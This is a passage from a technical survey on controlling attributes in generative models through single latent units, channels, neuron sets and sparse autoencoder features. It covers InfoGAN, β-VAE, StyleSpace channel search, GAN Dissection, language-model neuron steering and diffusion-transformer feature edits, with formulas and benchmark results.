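The first term trains each row of M to recover one attribute from the code. Training also makes the rows nearly perpendicular to each other, with lengths close to one. The code then splits into a part along the rows, roughly Mᵀy, and a remainder perpendicular to them. The second term is approximately the squared length of that remainder, so storing anything there increases this term. Storing information that the labels don't provide, such as the shape of a nose, reduces the reconstruction error enough to offset the increase, but storing a second copy of the attributes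 does not.

To give the picture new attributes y′, the user computes

z′ = z − Mᵀ(Mz − y′)

and decodes the result. In an invented example with one attribute and a two-number code, let M = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 0.5). Then Mz = 1, meaning glasses. Setting y′ to 0 gives z′ = (0.4, −0.3), for which Mz′ = 0. The remainder lies along (−0.8, 0.6), and its value is −0.5 both before and after the edit. The edit leaves the remainder exactly as it was, but whether the rest of the picture stays the same depends on the decoder.

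The method applies to any autoencoder with a latent vector. Li and colleagues also used it on restaurant reviews, where changing two labels changed the text from describing a pub near one hotel to describing a coffee shop near another place, without changing the customer rating.

Their main test used combinations of attributes that are missing from the training data. CelebA has no women with beards, so a model trained only on the label "beard" cannot separate having a beard from having a masculine jaw. With separate labels for gender and beard, each attribute gets its own row of M, and a user can request a combination that never occurred in training.

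Li and colleagues trained their own method, matrix subspace projection, as well as Fader Networks and AttGAN on all 40 CelebA attributes at once, then used a classifier to check the edited faces. AttGAN applies its classifier and discriminator to the finished picture instead of the latent code. For edits requesting a woman with a beard, the success rates were 52% for matrix subspace projection, 41% for AttGAN and 3% for Fader Networks. For a man with makeup, they were 52%, 35% and 2%. Changing gender shifted the beard score by 0.01 with matrix subspace projection, 0.09 with AttGAN and 0.28 with Fader Networks.

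These figures probably understate what Fader Networks can do, because the method works best with a single attribute, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier is another weak point, because if it was trained on CelebA, its training data also contained no bearded women. The ranking reversed for image quality. AttGAN did far better on a standard measure of similarity to real photographs, partly because some of its edits failed and left the photograph unchanged.

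The evaluation also did not include training a new classifier to recover the attributes from the remainder. M extracts attributes linearly, so nonlinear traces may remain. He et al. found such traces after linear erasure in CelebA embeddings, where a small neural network still recovered the attributes of new faces. Matrix subspace projection may do better because it also trains the encoder, but that would need to be tested.

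### InfoGAN

Someone without labels can still train a model to give a few units clear, separate effects. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divided the input of a generative adversarial network into noise and a short code c. An ordinary generator can ignore c. To prevent this, they added a network Q that estimates c from the finished picture x. The generator and Q minimise

V − λL, where L = E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c),

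while the discriminator maximises V, the usual adversarial objective. H(c) is the entropy of the code, which stays fixed, and E denotes an average over generated pictures. L is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and picture, and it reaches its maximum, H(c), when Q can recover the code perfectly.

For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. For the ten-way code, L quickly reached its maximum of ln 10, about 2.30. Changing that code usually changed the digit. After they matched each of its values to a digit, Q classified real digits with 5% error. One continuous code controlled the digit's slant and the other its width, and both still gave sensible images at twice the range used in training.

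On CelebA, Chen and colleagues used ten codes with ten values each. Some codes controlled pose, hairstyle and expression, and a subset of one code's values produced glasses. They judged these edits by eye and reported no measurement of collateral change.

The objective requires the code to be recoverable from the picture, but it doesn't specify how the picture should show it. L could be just as high if the code's ten values produced ten hairstyles, or ten combinations of hairstyle and expression, instead of ten digits. The noise can also keep all the information it carries, as long as the code can still be recovered.

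### The β-VAE

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, changed one number in the objective of the variational autoencoder. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards reconstruction, and the second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution q(z | x) and a standard Gaussian p(z). An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1, and the β-VAE uses a larger value.

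The penalty discourages units from carrying information. If the encoder gives a unit the mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unit adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) to the KL term. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, the unit adds zero and carries no information. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it adds about 2.3, so at β = 4 the unit has to improve the log-likelihood of the picture by more than 9 to lower the total loss. Higgins and colleagues expected this penalty to produce an efficient code in which separate units represent independent sources of variation.

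On CelebA, with β = 250, single units of the β-VAE changed pose, expression and hairstyle, while the corresponding units of an ordinary variational autoencoder also changed gender and other attributes. On pictures of chairs, the β-VAE could produce an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination missing from the data. But high values of β blur the pictures and can remove attributes that affect few pixels. The β-VAE did not separate sunglasses cleanly, while InfoGAN sometimes did, so the β-VAE is a poor choice for the eyeglasses edit.

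### Why someone has to look at each unit

Neither label-free objective uses attribute names, so the trained units are numbered but have no descriptions. Users usually find out what a unit does through a latent traversal, varying that unit while holding the others fixed and looking at the resulting pictures. The unit may not match any attribute that a person would choose. Varying one β-VAE unit turned an elderly man into a younger woman, and on simple shapes the model spread rotation over two units. Theorists have proved that no label-free objective can guarantee units that match the intended attributes without further assumptions about the data or the model.

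A traversal should start from several pictures, because a unit's effect can vary. In InfoGAN's chair model, one code rotated every chair, but the same value gave different angles for different types of chair. The user may also have to repeat the inspection after retraining. For 3D faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues chose from five runs those that most resembled earlier results obtained with labels, so these examples don't show how often InfoGAN finds such codes.

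Even choosing β requires some labels or visual inspection. Higgins and colleagues suggest either scoring several values of β on a small labelled set or inspecting traversals for each value. Reconstruction error can't replace these checks, because the sharpest reconstructions often came from the most entangled codes.

### Later tests and successors

Higgins and colleagues built a test set, now called dSprites, of 737,280 pictures of simple shapes whose position, size and rotation are known. Their score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses differences between the codes of paired pictures to predict which property the two pictures in each pair share. The β-VAE scored 99.2%, InfoGAN 73.5% and an ordinary variational autoencoder 61.6%.

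*Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (Wang and Yao, 2024) repeated the comparison with ten runs per method. On the same kind of score, the β-VAE reached only 0.86 and InfoGAN 0.76. On modularity, which measures whether each unit carries at most one property, the β-VAE scored 0.82, below the ordinary autoencoder's 0.87, and InfoGAN scored 0.56. This is not an exact replication, because the architecture and length of training differed from the original experiments, but it shows that the β-VAE's near-perfect score depends on the set-up and the measure.

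Several later methods target the mixing between units more directly. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) describes how β-TCVAE splits the β-VAE's penalty into three parts. One part, the total correlation, measures statistical dependence between units. FactorVAE penalises that dependence using a discriminator. InfoGAN-CR generates sets of pictures that share the value of one code and adds a term that makes the effects of different codes easier to tell apart. In Wang and Yao's test, InfoGAN-CR scored 0.95 for modularity, and their own TC-GAN, which combines InfoGAN's objective with a penalty on total correlation, scored 0.98. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) addresses the blur by training at several values of β and using a diffusion model to restore the lost information.

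*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that learns the velocities needed to carry noise to data. Its encoder turns a picture into 20 vectors, each meant to hold one attribute. The model divides the velocity at each place in the picture among these vectors, and training penalises overlap between their shares. To edit, the user replaces one vector with the corresponding vector from another picture, so the unit being edited is a whole vector.

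On a benchmark with seven known properties, their model scored 0.71 for disentanglement, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier diffusion method and about 0.3 for the best methods based on variational autoencoders and adversarial networks. The comparison includes successors of the β-VAE, but not the β-VAE itself or InfoGAN. Increasing the number of vectors from 10 to 30 raised the disentanglement score from 0.65 to 0.76 but lowered completeness, which measures how far each property is concentrated in one vector. Completeness also matters for editing, because replacing one vector may not be enough if two carry the target attribute.

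Recent methods that use labels often start from a trained diffusion model. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) uses labels to find directions in the latent space of an autoencoder with a diffusion decoder. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) still uses adversarial training to change the attribute, but generates the picture with a diffusion model.

*All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate sliders for each attribute with one sparse autoencoder, trained on the text embeddings of 52,000 prompts covering 52 facial attributes. The slider usually moves several features at once, so it is not a single-unit edit. The paper does measure whether a face-recognition network still identifies the same person, which is the test missing from *Fader Networks*.

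### Choosing a method

Labels are usually worth getting when the target attribute is already known, because a label-free method may never give that attribute its own unit. Labeling the attributes that tend to accompany it also helps. Label-free training makes more sense for exploring what varies in a dataset. The released unit is still a good option when labels are scarce and the classes differ in their averages.

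| Method | Labels needed | Training | Type of unit | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released unit | Enough to estimate q | Standard, plus one projection per update; sampling chains must converge | On/off | That the other units hold no information about the class |
| Fader Networks | Target attribute, for every training picture | Adversarial; needs a slow increase in λ | Trained on 0 and 1, usable as a slider | That the code has lost the attribute, or that correlated features stay fixed |
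| Matrix subspace projection | Target attribute and preferably its correlates, for every training example | No discriminator for the attributes; a formula sets the loss weight | Trained on 0 and 1, usable as a slider | That the remainder has lost the attribute, or that unseen combinations look right |
| InfoGAN | None | Adversarial; can be unstable | Discrete or continuous, chosen in advance | That any code matches the target attribute |
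| β-VAE | None, though a few help in choosing β | Stable | Continuous | That any unit matches the target attribute, or that small details survive |
| Flow matching (Chi and colleagues) | None | Regression on velocities, plus an overlap penalty | Vector | That only one vector carries the target attribute |

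## Finding a controlling unit in a trained generator

The methods described so far give a unit its role during training. Someone who has only a finished model must search it for a unit that already controls the target attribute. Most searches score every unit by how closely its value follows the attribute, then change the values of the best candidates and look at the output. This second step is essential because a unit can follow an attribute perfectly without affecting it, like unit C in the cartoon-face example.

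### The sentiment unit

In an early case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*) trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and updates a list of internal values at each step. This one had 4,096 of these values, or units, and its training used no sentiment labels.

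To find out what the network had learned, they ran it over labelled reviews and recorded the final value of every unit. They then fitted a logistic classifier to predict from these values whether a review was positive. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, drove most of the classifier's weights to zero, and one unit stood out. On film reviews, its values formed two separate peaks, one for each class. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

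Radford and colleagues then had the network generate reviews with this unit fixed at +1 or −1 at every step. The +1 samples were mostly enthusiastic ("Best hammock ever!"). The −1 samples all contained complaints, but some also contained praise. One began "Great little item" and then complained about attaching it to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that the training data may explain this praise, since it had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

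This is reasonable evidence of control, although they published only five samples for each setting and didn't report how often the edit worked. It isn't evidence of isolation, because the network generated each review from scratch, so there was no original review to compare it with.

Radford and colleagues also concluded that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the unit from the classifier's inputs. Accuracy on four sets of reviews changed by less than 0.7 percentage points, and rose slightly on one set. Classifiers trained on 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than one trained on the sentiment unit alone, so other units must also hold a good deal of information about sentiment.

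Donnelly and Roegiest's test involved reading reviews, not generating them, so it doesn't show how much those other units affect the output. If they do affect it, they could be another reason praise survived in the negative samples. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network, they found a similar unit with the opposite sign. As with the released unit, an editor has to check which direction makes reviews more positive.

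### Switching units off and on in a scene generator

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) searched for controlling units in adversarial networks that generate pictures of rooms and churches. Each unit was one channel of an inner layer, and an editor can change that channel at a single place in the picture.

Scoring a channel starts with enlarging its map to the size of the picture and marking the places where it exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, then marks the area covered by an object such as a table. The score is the intersection over union, the area inside both marks divided by the area inside at least one. One channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, material and viewpoint. In that layer, 31 of the 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables.

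Scoring a unit reliably requires many pictures. People who looked at the 20 pictures that most activated one living-room channel called it a sofa unit, but over 1,000 pictures it was mostly active on ceilings.

To test for control, Bau and colleagues switched units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to their average value where the object is present. The average causal effect of a set of units U on an object c is

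δ = E[c with U on] − E[c with U off],

where E is an average over pictures and positions, and the segmentation network measures how much of the object appears. They found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for sets. There are far too many sets of 20 units out of 512 to try each one. Instead, they gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1 for how far to force it, adjusted the weights by gradient descent to increase δ, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights. A penalty on the size of the weights favoured small sets.

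In a generator of conference rooms, switching off the set of 20 units linked to people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs shrank them but rarely removed them. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training picture of that kind of scene contains it.

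Whether an object could be added also depended on the surroundings. Switching on 20 door units in a church picture could add a door to a wall or replace a window with one, in a size and style that suited the building. The same change had no visible effect in the sky or on a tree, because later layers suppressed it. So a unit that seems to do nothing in one picture may work well in another.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) switched off the 20 most tree-specific units and measured the effect on 10,000 church pictures. The tree area fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. But nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also be able to produce trees. Similarly, they found that the value of a window unit in a kitchen generator predicted with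 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would have a large window, yet large windows often appeared while the unit was inactive.

### The latent spaces of StyleGAN2

Bau and colleagues needed sets of units to control most objects. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, had more success with single units in StyleGAN2, an adversarial network with an unusual internal structure. It computes a picture in stages:

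z → w → s → picture

The vector z contains 512 random numbers. A small network turns it into w, which also has 512 numbers. Each layer ℓ of the generator then computes its own style parameters from w by a linear map plus a constant:

s_ℓ = A_ℓw + b_ℓ

Each style parameter scales the weights that its layer applies to one channel. A generator of 1,024 × 1,024 pictures has 9,088 style parameters, which make up StyleSpace. Of these, 6,048 control the channels that build the picture, and 3,040 control how those channels become colours. Some editors use another space, W+, which gives each of the 18 layers a separate copy of w, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

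Changing one entry of w generally changes the style parameters in every layer, because each A_ℓ mixes all the entries. Changing one entry in W+ affects a whole layer. Changing one style parameter affects a single channel, so a style parameter is a better candidate for controlling one attribute. StyleSpace also scored as the most disentangled of these spaces.

The generator normally computes all 9,088 style parameters from 512 numbers, so most combinations of these parameters never occur in its ordinary output. Changing one parameter alone usually creates one that never occurs. The picture may still look natural, but the edit doesn't show that the generator ever varies that attribute this way in its ordinary output.

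### Searching for channels that act on one region

Wu and colleagues first looked for style channels that affect only one part of the picture, such as the hair or the mouth. This search needs a segmentation network but no examples of an attribute. For each of 1,000 generated pictures, they computed how strongly a small change in each channel would alter each place in the picture. They computed these gradient maps on a 32 × 32 grid to save time.

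They then compared each gradient map G with each region M. They chose a threshold t so that the area where G exceeds t has the same size as the region, and calculated the overlap coefficient

OC = |(G > t) ∩ M| / |M|²,

where the vertical bars count grid cells. Squaring the size of the region favours small ones, because a close match with a small region shows more precise localisation. For example, suppose the overlap is 60 cells for a region of 100 cells and 12 cells for a region of 20. Both overlaps cover 60% of the region, but the scores are 60/10,000 = 0.006 and 12/400 = 0.03.

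A channel counted as locally active if the same region had the highest score in most of the 1,000 pictures, and if the next most common region came top at most half as often. The results varied widely between generators:

| Generator | Channels searched | Locally active | Regions with the most channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 6,048 | 1,871 (31%) | Clothes, hair |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (8%) | Bed |
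| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15%) | Windows, wheels |

Most of these channels were in the middle layers. None of the 3,040 colour-conversion parameters was locally active, and changing them shifted colours over large areas of the picture.

A channel that acts on only one region may not control an attribute that a person would name. Wu and colleagues took the ten most localised channels for each region of the face and judged how many made a meaningful change. All ten did for eyebrows and nine for hair, but only four for ears. The useful ear channels separately controlled the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring.

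### Searching from a few example images

To find a channel that controls a named attribute, Wu and colleagues collected pictures with that attribute and looked for style parameters with unusual values in those pictures.

1. Over many generated pictures, compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each style parameter.
2. For each example with the attribute, express every style parameter s as its distance from the mean in standard deviations, δ = (s − μ)/σ.
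3. Over the examples, compute the mean μᵉ and standard deviation σᵉ of δ for each channel.
4. Rank the channels by θ = |μᵉ|/σᵉ.

A high θ means the examples differ from the average picture in the same direction and by similar amounts. Suppose three grey-haired faces have δ values of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 on one channel and −1, 2 and 5 on another. Both channels have a mean of 2, but their standard deviations are 0.2 and 3, so θ is 10 for the first channel and 0.67 for the second.

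Like θ, the class-difference vector q in the Boltzmann machine method comes from a difference between averages, but q shapes the training, whereas θ only ranks units that already exist. Both also pick up whatever tends to accompany the attribute in the examples, such as glasses when the attribute is grey hair, so someone still has to change each candidate channel and look at the resulting picture.

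The full test began with the 40 attributes in CelebA. Wu and colleagues dropped 14 that were rare in the generated faces, too subjective or close to the normal state of a face, such as having no beard. For each of the other 26, they used a classifier to pick 1,000 strong examples, ranked the channels and examined the top 30 by hand. They found at least one single channel that controlled the attribute for 16 of the 26:

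| Single channels found | Attributes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gender, smile, lipstick, earrings, black hair, grey hair, sideburns, goatee, double chin, hat |
| 2 | Blond hair |
| 4 | Glasses, receding hairline, suit or tie |
| 5 | Wavy hair |
| 8 | Bangs |
| None | Young, chubby, big nose, big lips, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, brown hair, straight hair |

For 14 of the 16, the channel with the highest θ worked, though one of these, the earring channel, also changed gender.

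The search can also work with far fewer examples. Wu and colleagues repeated it for sideburns, smiles and grey hair with 10, 20 and 30 randomly chosen examples, and counted a success if the top five channels included one they had already verified. Restricting the search to channels that were locally active in the relevant region, such as the mouth for smiles, raised the success rate above 92% with 20 examples. All three attributes had a known controlling channel, so this rate doesn't measure how often the search would produce a false candidate for an attribute without one.

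### Why ten attributes had no single channel

Wu and colleagues point out that the ten attributes are correlated with others in the training photographs, such as big lips with skin colour and high cheekbones with smiling. But correlation can't be the whole explanation, because glasses are correlated with age and still have four channels of their own.

A better explanation for "young" is that the word covers several visible changes. The generator has separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, so making a face look younger means changing more than one of them. Lipstick and sideburns are each a single visible feature. Gender fits this explanation less well, because it affects much of the face, yet one channel controlled it. That channel changed the face only slightly and did not change the hairstyle, but this was enough for viewers to see a different gender. If the target had included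 hairstyle, one channel would not have been enough.

The search method accounts for some of the other failures. The region search found one channel for arched eyebrows and another for bushy eyebrows, both of which the example search had missed. That brings the number of attributes with a single channel to at least 18 of the 26. The scoring formula may also explain the failure for brown hair. If brown is close to the average hair colour in the generated faces, brown-haired examples will be near the mean on the hair-colour channels and will get a low θ.

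Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023), in *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, searched the same face generator with a different method. They computed how much a small change in each style parameter would change an attribute classifier's output, averaged this over 20 to 50 examples, and examined the channels with the largest effects in each layer. They found the same channels as Wu and colleagues for lipstick, gender, grey hair and goatees, so it is unlikely that either ranking was due to chance.

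They also report a channel for "young", but it controls wrinkles, and they note that age also shows in the hair and eyebrows. So whether "young" has a single channel depends partly on how much must change for the edit to count. They list three channels for "chubby". The two strongest are also in their list for smiling, which suggests that the generator itself mixes the two attributes.

Editing several channels at once allows larger changes, but it may not protect the other features. When Yan and colleagues replaced their single channel for glasses with a group, the change in the classifier's score for glasses rose from 2.61 to 5.28 standard deviations. The average change in the other attributes also doubled, from 0.35 to 0.71. For grey hair, the group edit was sometimes unreliable. Yan and colleagues recommend using a single channel whenever one is enough.

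### Sets of neurons in language models

Recent work on language models mostly uses sets of neurons. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets that make a model perform a task, such as translating an English word into French, when the prompt doesn't explain the task. They define a neuron as a single entry in an attention head's output, and a set can span many layers.

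For each neuron, they computed the difference a′ between its average activation in prompts with ten worked examples and its average in prompts with none. They also computed the gradient g, which estimates how much raising the neuron's activation would increase the correct next token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability). The product g × a′ predicts the effect of adding a′ to that neuron's activation. They selected the neurons with the largest predicted effects, then repeatedly adjusted which neurons to include and how far to move each one, keeping the number of neurons within a fixed limit.

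The tests covered 12 tasks on three models and used different words from those in the search. With no edit, average accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.28, depending on the model and the type of task. Editing 64 neurons, fewer than 0.1% of those available, raised it to between 0.86 and 0.98. Sets of 4 to 32 neurons were often enough.

Without the repeated adjustment, 64 neurons gave average accuracies of only 0.53 to 0.74. The adjustment helps partly because the initial ranking can be wrong. In one model's translation task, even some of the 16 neurons with the best predictions made the correct word less likely. The neurons also interact, so the best strength for one depends on the strength of another. Scoring units one at a time, as the StyleSpace search does, would miss a pair that works only in combination.

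Ernst and colleagues also steered longer answers towards 500 concepts in each of two models. A language model graded whether the answers contained the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. Sets of 64 neurons did about as well as older methods that shift every neuron in a layer, but matching the best recent methods took about 1,000 neurons or more.

Many of these neurons were not specific to one concept. In the larger model, 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the 256-neuron sets for 150 concepts that could be steered well. These shared neurons may help to express concepts in general, so an editor can't assume that every neuron in a successful set is part of how the model represents the target attribute.

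In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) tested whether an edit preserves the meaning of a sentence. They looked for neurons that were more active on one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or gender-neutral) than on the other two. They then asked a model to rewrite a sentence in one of these forms and switched off the neurons they had found for the other two. As a baseline, they made the same request with no neurons switched off.

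The prompt already asked for the target form, so the neurons had little additional effect on the wording, and the largest increase in the share of target words was 0.89 percentage points. Neutral wording increased in only one of four tests. Two earlier methods of choosing neurons often caused larger changes in the wrong direction. One of them reduced the share of neutral words by 10.42 points when the target was neutral.

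Two people then judged 200 rewrites from each condition:

| Judgement | Annotator | Prompt only | With neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the target gender form | 1 | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Has the target gender form | 2 | 86.9% | 94.4% |
| Keeps the meaning | 1 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Keeps the meaning | 2 | 93.4% | 85.9% |

Both annotators saw better control, but they disagreed about how well the edit preserved meaning. You et al. attribute the disagreement to subjective judgements about small changes in phrasing. They may be right, but if the second annotator's standard is the better one, the edit damaged the meaning of about one sentence in thirteen that the prompt alone would have preserved. More annotators and a precise definition of "meaning" would help settle the question.

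### Should an editor expect one unit per attribute?

The face results support a limited version of this hope. An attribute that describes one visible feature often has a channel that controls it, at least in a generator where each style parameter acts on a single channel. But attributes and channels don't match one to one. Three of the eight channels for bangs also control a receding hairline, and the same channel controls both black and blond hair. These channels probably set quantities such as how far the hair covers the forehead or how light the hair is, and each label covers only part of the range.

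If language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, as Templeton and colleagues assume, there is less reason to expect single units to control concepts in them. The results with sets of neurons are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a single neuron might work as well as the set. Failing to find such a unit is also only weak evidence that none exists, as the eyebrow channels show.

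### How to run the search

A search through thousands of units will also turn up some that match by chance. Suppose that 6,048 channels are independent and normally distributed, and θ is computed from ten faces chosen at random. The best channel will typically score about 2 by chance. With 30 faces, that score falls to about 0.8. Real channels are not independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why the final check needs samples that were not used in the search.

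1. Define the target attribute as a visible change, and list the changes that should accompany it. If the attribute covers several separate changes, as "young" does, consider searching for each one.
2. Generate a large number of samples and label them with a classifier or by hand. Check that the attribute occurs often enough. Wu and colleagues required at least 5% of generated faces to have it and at least 5% to lack it when they compared latent spaces.
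3. Set aside a random part of the samples for the final test. In the rest, choose examples that vary in age, gender and anything else that tends to accompany the attribute.
4. Choose which units to search. In an image generator, start with the middle layers, and use a region search to narrow the list if the attribute belongs to one part of the picture.
5. Score every unit with θ, the overlap with a region, or the gradient of a classifier. Using two different scores helps, because each can miss units that the other finds.
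6. Change each of the top 5 to 30 units separately, in both directions and on several samples. Discard any unit that leaves the target attribute unchanged.
7. For the remaining units, check the other features, especially those that are correlated with the target. Choose one unit, direction and range of edit strengths.
8. If no single unit works, search for a small set and adjust the strengths together. Try removing each unit from the set to see whether it is needed.
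9. Apply the chosen edit to the samples set aside in step 3 without making further adjustments. Count how often the target attribute changes, and measure the collateral change.
10. Repeat the test with randomly chosen units from the same layer. When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units that caused visual flaws, a standard measure of distance from real pictures fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.
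11. Report how many units and attributes the search covered, including the attributes for which it found nothing.

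## Editing sparse autoencoder features

Searching a language model's raw neurons mostly finds sets of neurons, many of them shared between concepts. A sparse autoencoder provides another set of candidate features, and an edit changes the value of one of them. Most of the difficulty is in choosing a feature whose effect matches the target attribute.

### The edit step by step

As before, x is the model's activation vector, fᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, and b is a constant vector.

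1. Run the model up to the layer that the autoencoder covers, and take the activation x.
2. Encode x to get the feature activities, then decode them unchanged to get the reconstruction x̂ = b + Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ.
3. Store the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
4. Replace the chosen activity fᵢ with the value c and decode again, which gives x̂ + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.
5. Add e back, pass the result to the next layer and let the model continue.

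Templeton and colleagues edited Claude 3 Sonnet this way. The activation that the next layer receives is

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.

If an editor skips step 5, the next layer receives x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ − e, so the edit also removes everything the dictionary failed to capture (up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet). Arad and colleagues decode without restoring the error, so their outputs include this disturbance. An editor can test for it by clamping a feature at the value it already has. This changes nothing when the error is restored, so any change in the output when it is left out comes from the autoencoder's inaccuracy.

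The other common edit adds the decoder direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αdᵢ.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) sets α to a multiple of the feature's highest activity in training. The vector αdᵢ is then the same for every token, so the program can compute it once and doesn't have to run the autoencoder during generation.

Clamping and adding give the same result when the feature is inactive and α = c. The feature is usually inactive when an editor wants to introduce something new, since few features are active on any one token. The two methods differ when the feature is already active. Suppose its activity on three tokens is 0, 4 and 10. Clamping it at 10 adds 10dᵢ, 6dᵢ and 0 to the three activations, while adding 10dᵢ changes all three by the full amount and raises the feature's activity on the third token to 20. The difference matters more for removal. Clamping at 0 adds 0, −4dᵢ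 and −10dᵢ, so it changes only the tokens where the feature was active. Adding −10dᵢ also changes the first token, where there was nothing to remove.

Neither edit affects only one feature. If the edited activation were encoded again, the values of features with similar decoder directions would also have changed. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses this overlap to predict how strongly each feature must be edited before the model's behaviour changes.

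Strengths also need a unit. Templeton and colleagues expressed c as a multiple of the feature's highest activity in the training data, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) instead gave the length of the added vector. In the layers they edited, the average activation had a length of about 1,577 in the language model Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a vector of length 100 would therefore change the activations only slightly in Qwen3-1.7B but overwhelm them in Llama-3.1-8B.

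### Finding an image feature from a text request

To get a red dress in a generated picture, a user has to find one suitable feature among thousands of unlabeled ones. D-Scope, which Xu and colleagues published in September 2026, finds one by comparing the user's request with the pictures that activate each feature. It works on diffusion transformers, which divide a picture into a grid of patches and compute an activation vector for each patch. Each sparse autoencoder dictionary has 18,432 features for activation vectors of 1,152 numbers.

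Each dictionary has to be prepared only once. Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures and, for each feature, kept the 64 in which it was most active, cropped to the area around its strongest response. They then passed the crops through SigLIP 2, a network that maps pictures and text to vectors so that a picture and a fitting description have a high cosine similarity. The average of the 64 vectors, weighted by the feature's activity, represents the feature in the search. They excluded features that were active in fewer than 64 pictures.

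The simplest search picks the feature whose average vector is closest to the vector for "red dress". It can end up with a feature for dresses of any colour, because the request names an object as well as a colour. The contrastive search removes the object first:

r = t("red dress") − t("dress"),

where t gives the text vector, and then picks the feature closest to r. If the original prompt asked for a green dress, the search subtracts the vector for "green dress" instead.

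To make the edit, a segmentation network marks the dress in the unedited picture. The generator then starts again from the same prompt and noise, and at every denoising step the program changes the activation h of each patch p to

h′ₚ = hₚ + MₚρRd̂.

Mₚ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it, d̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and R is the typical length of an unedited activation at that step. A strength of ρ = 0.3 therefore moves each patch of the dress by 30% of the typical activation length. The program adds the direction only inside the marked region, but the rest of the picture can still change because later layers pass information between patches.

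### Results on 1,000 image edits

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 100 targets, 20 each for colour, material, pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair) and state or shape (such as an open umbrella). Five of the ten prompts for each target don't mention the attribute, and the other five conflict with the target. They measured target gain as the increase in SigLIP 2 cosine similarity between the request and a crop around the target region.

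The single features were compared with a direction built from paired images. A second picture was generated from a prompt describing the finished edit, and the region's average activation in the original picture was subtracted from its average in the second. This direction can use all 1,152 numbers freely and draws on a picture that already shows the desired result. The best single features still reached 86% of its target gain in SANA-Sprint, 78% in Nitro-1-PixArt and 86% in SANA-Sprint's slower teacher model. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries tested in each generator, the figures were 79%, 69% and 82%. Colours and patterns were easier to change than states and shapes.

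Xu and colleagues measured collateral change with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). LPIPS feeds two pictures through an image-recognition network and compares its internal activations at matching positions. The weights in LPIPS come from human judgements of which pictures look alike, so it tracks visible differences better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Identical pictures score 0, and larger values mean a greater difference. Xu and colleagues averaged LPIPS over the area outside the target region, leaving a 12-pixel margin around it.

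The table shows results for a dictionary with the highest target gain in each generator. All values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Generator | Direction | Target gain | LPIPS outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | One feature, simple search | 26.2 | 164.3 |
| | One feature, contrastive search | 33.4 | 165.6 |
| | Paired images | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | One feature, simple search | 20.0 | 58.4 |
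| | One feature, contrastive search | 22.6 | 54.3 |
| | Paired images | 29.0 | 59.5 |
| SANA teacher | One feature, simple search | 23.1 | 224.4 |
| | One feature, contrastive search | 30.0 | 242.0 |
| | Paired images | 34.8 | 219.2 |

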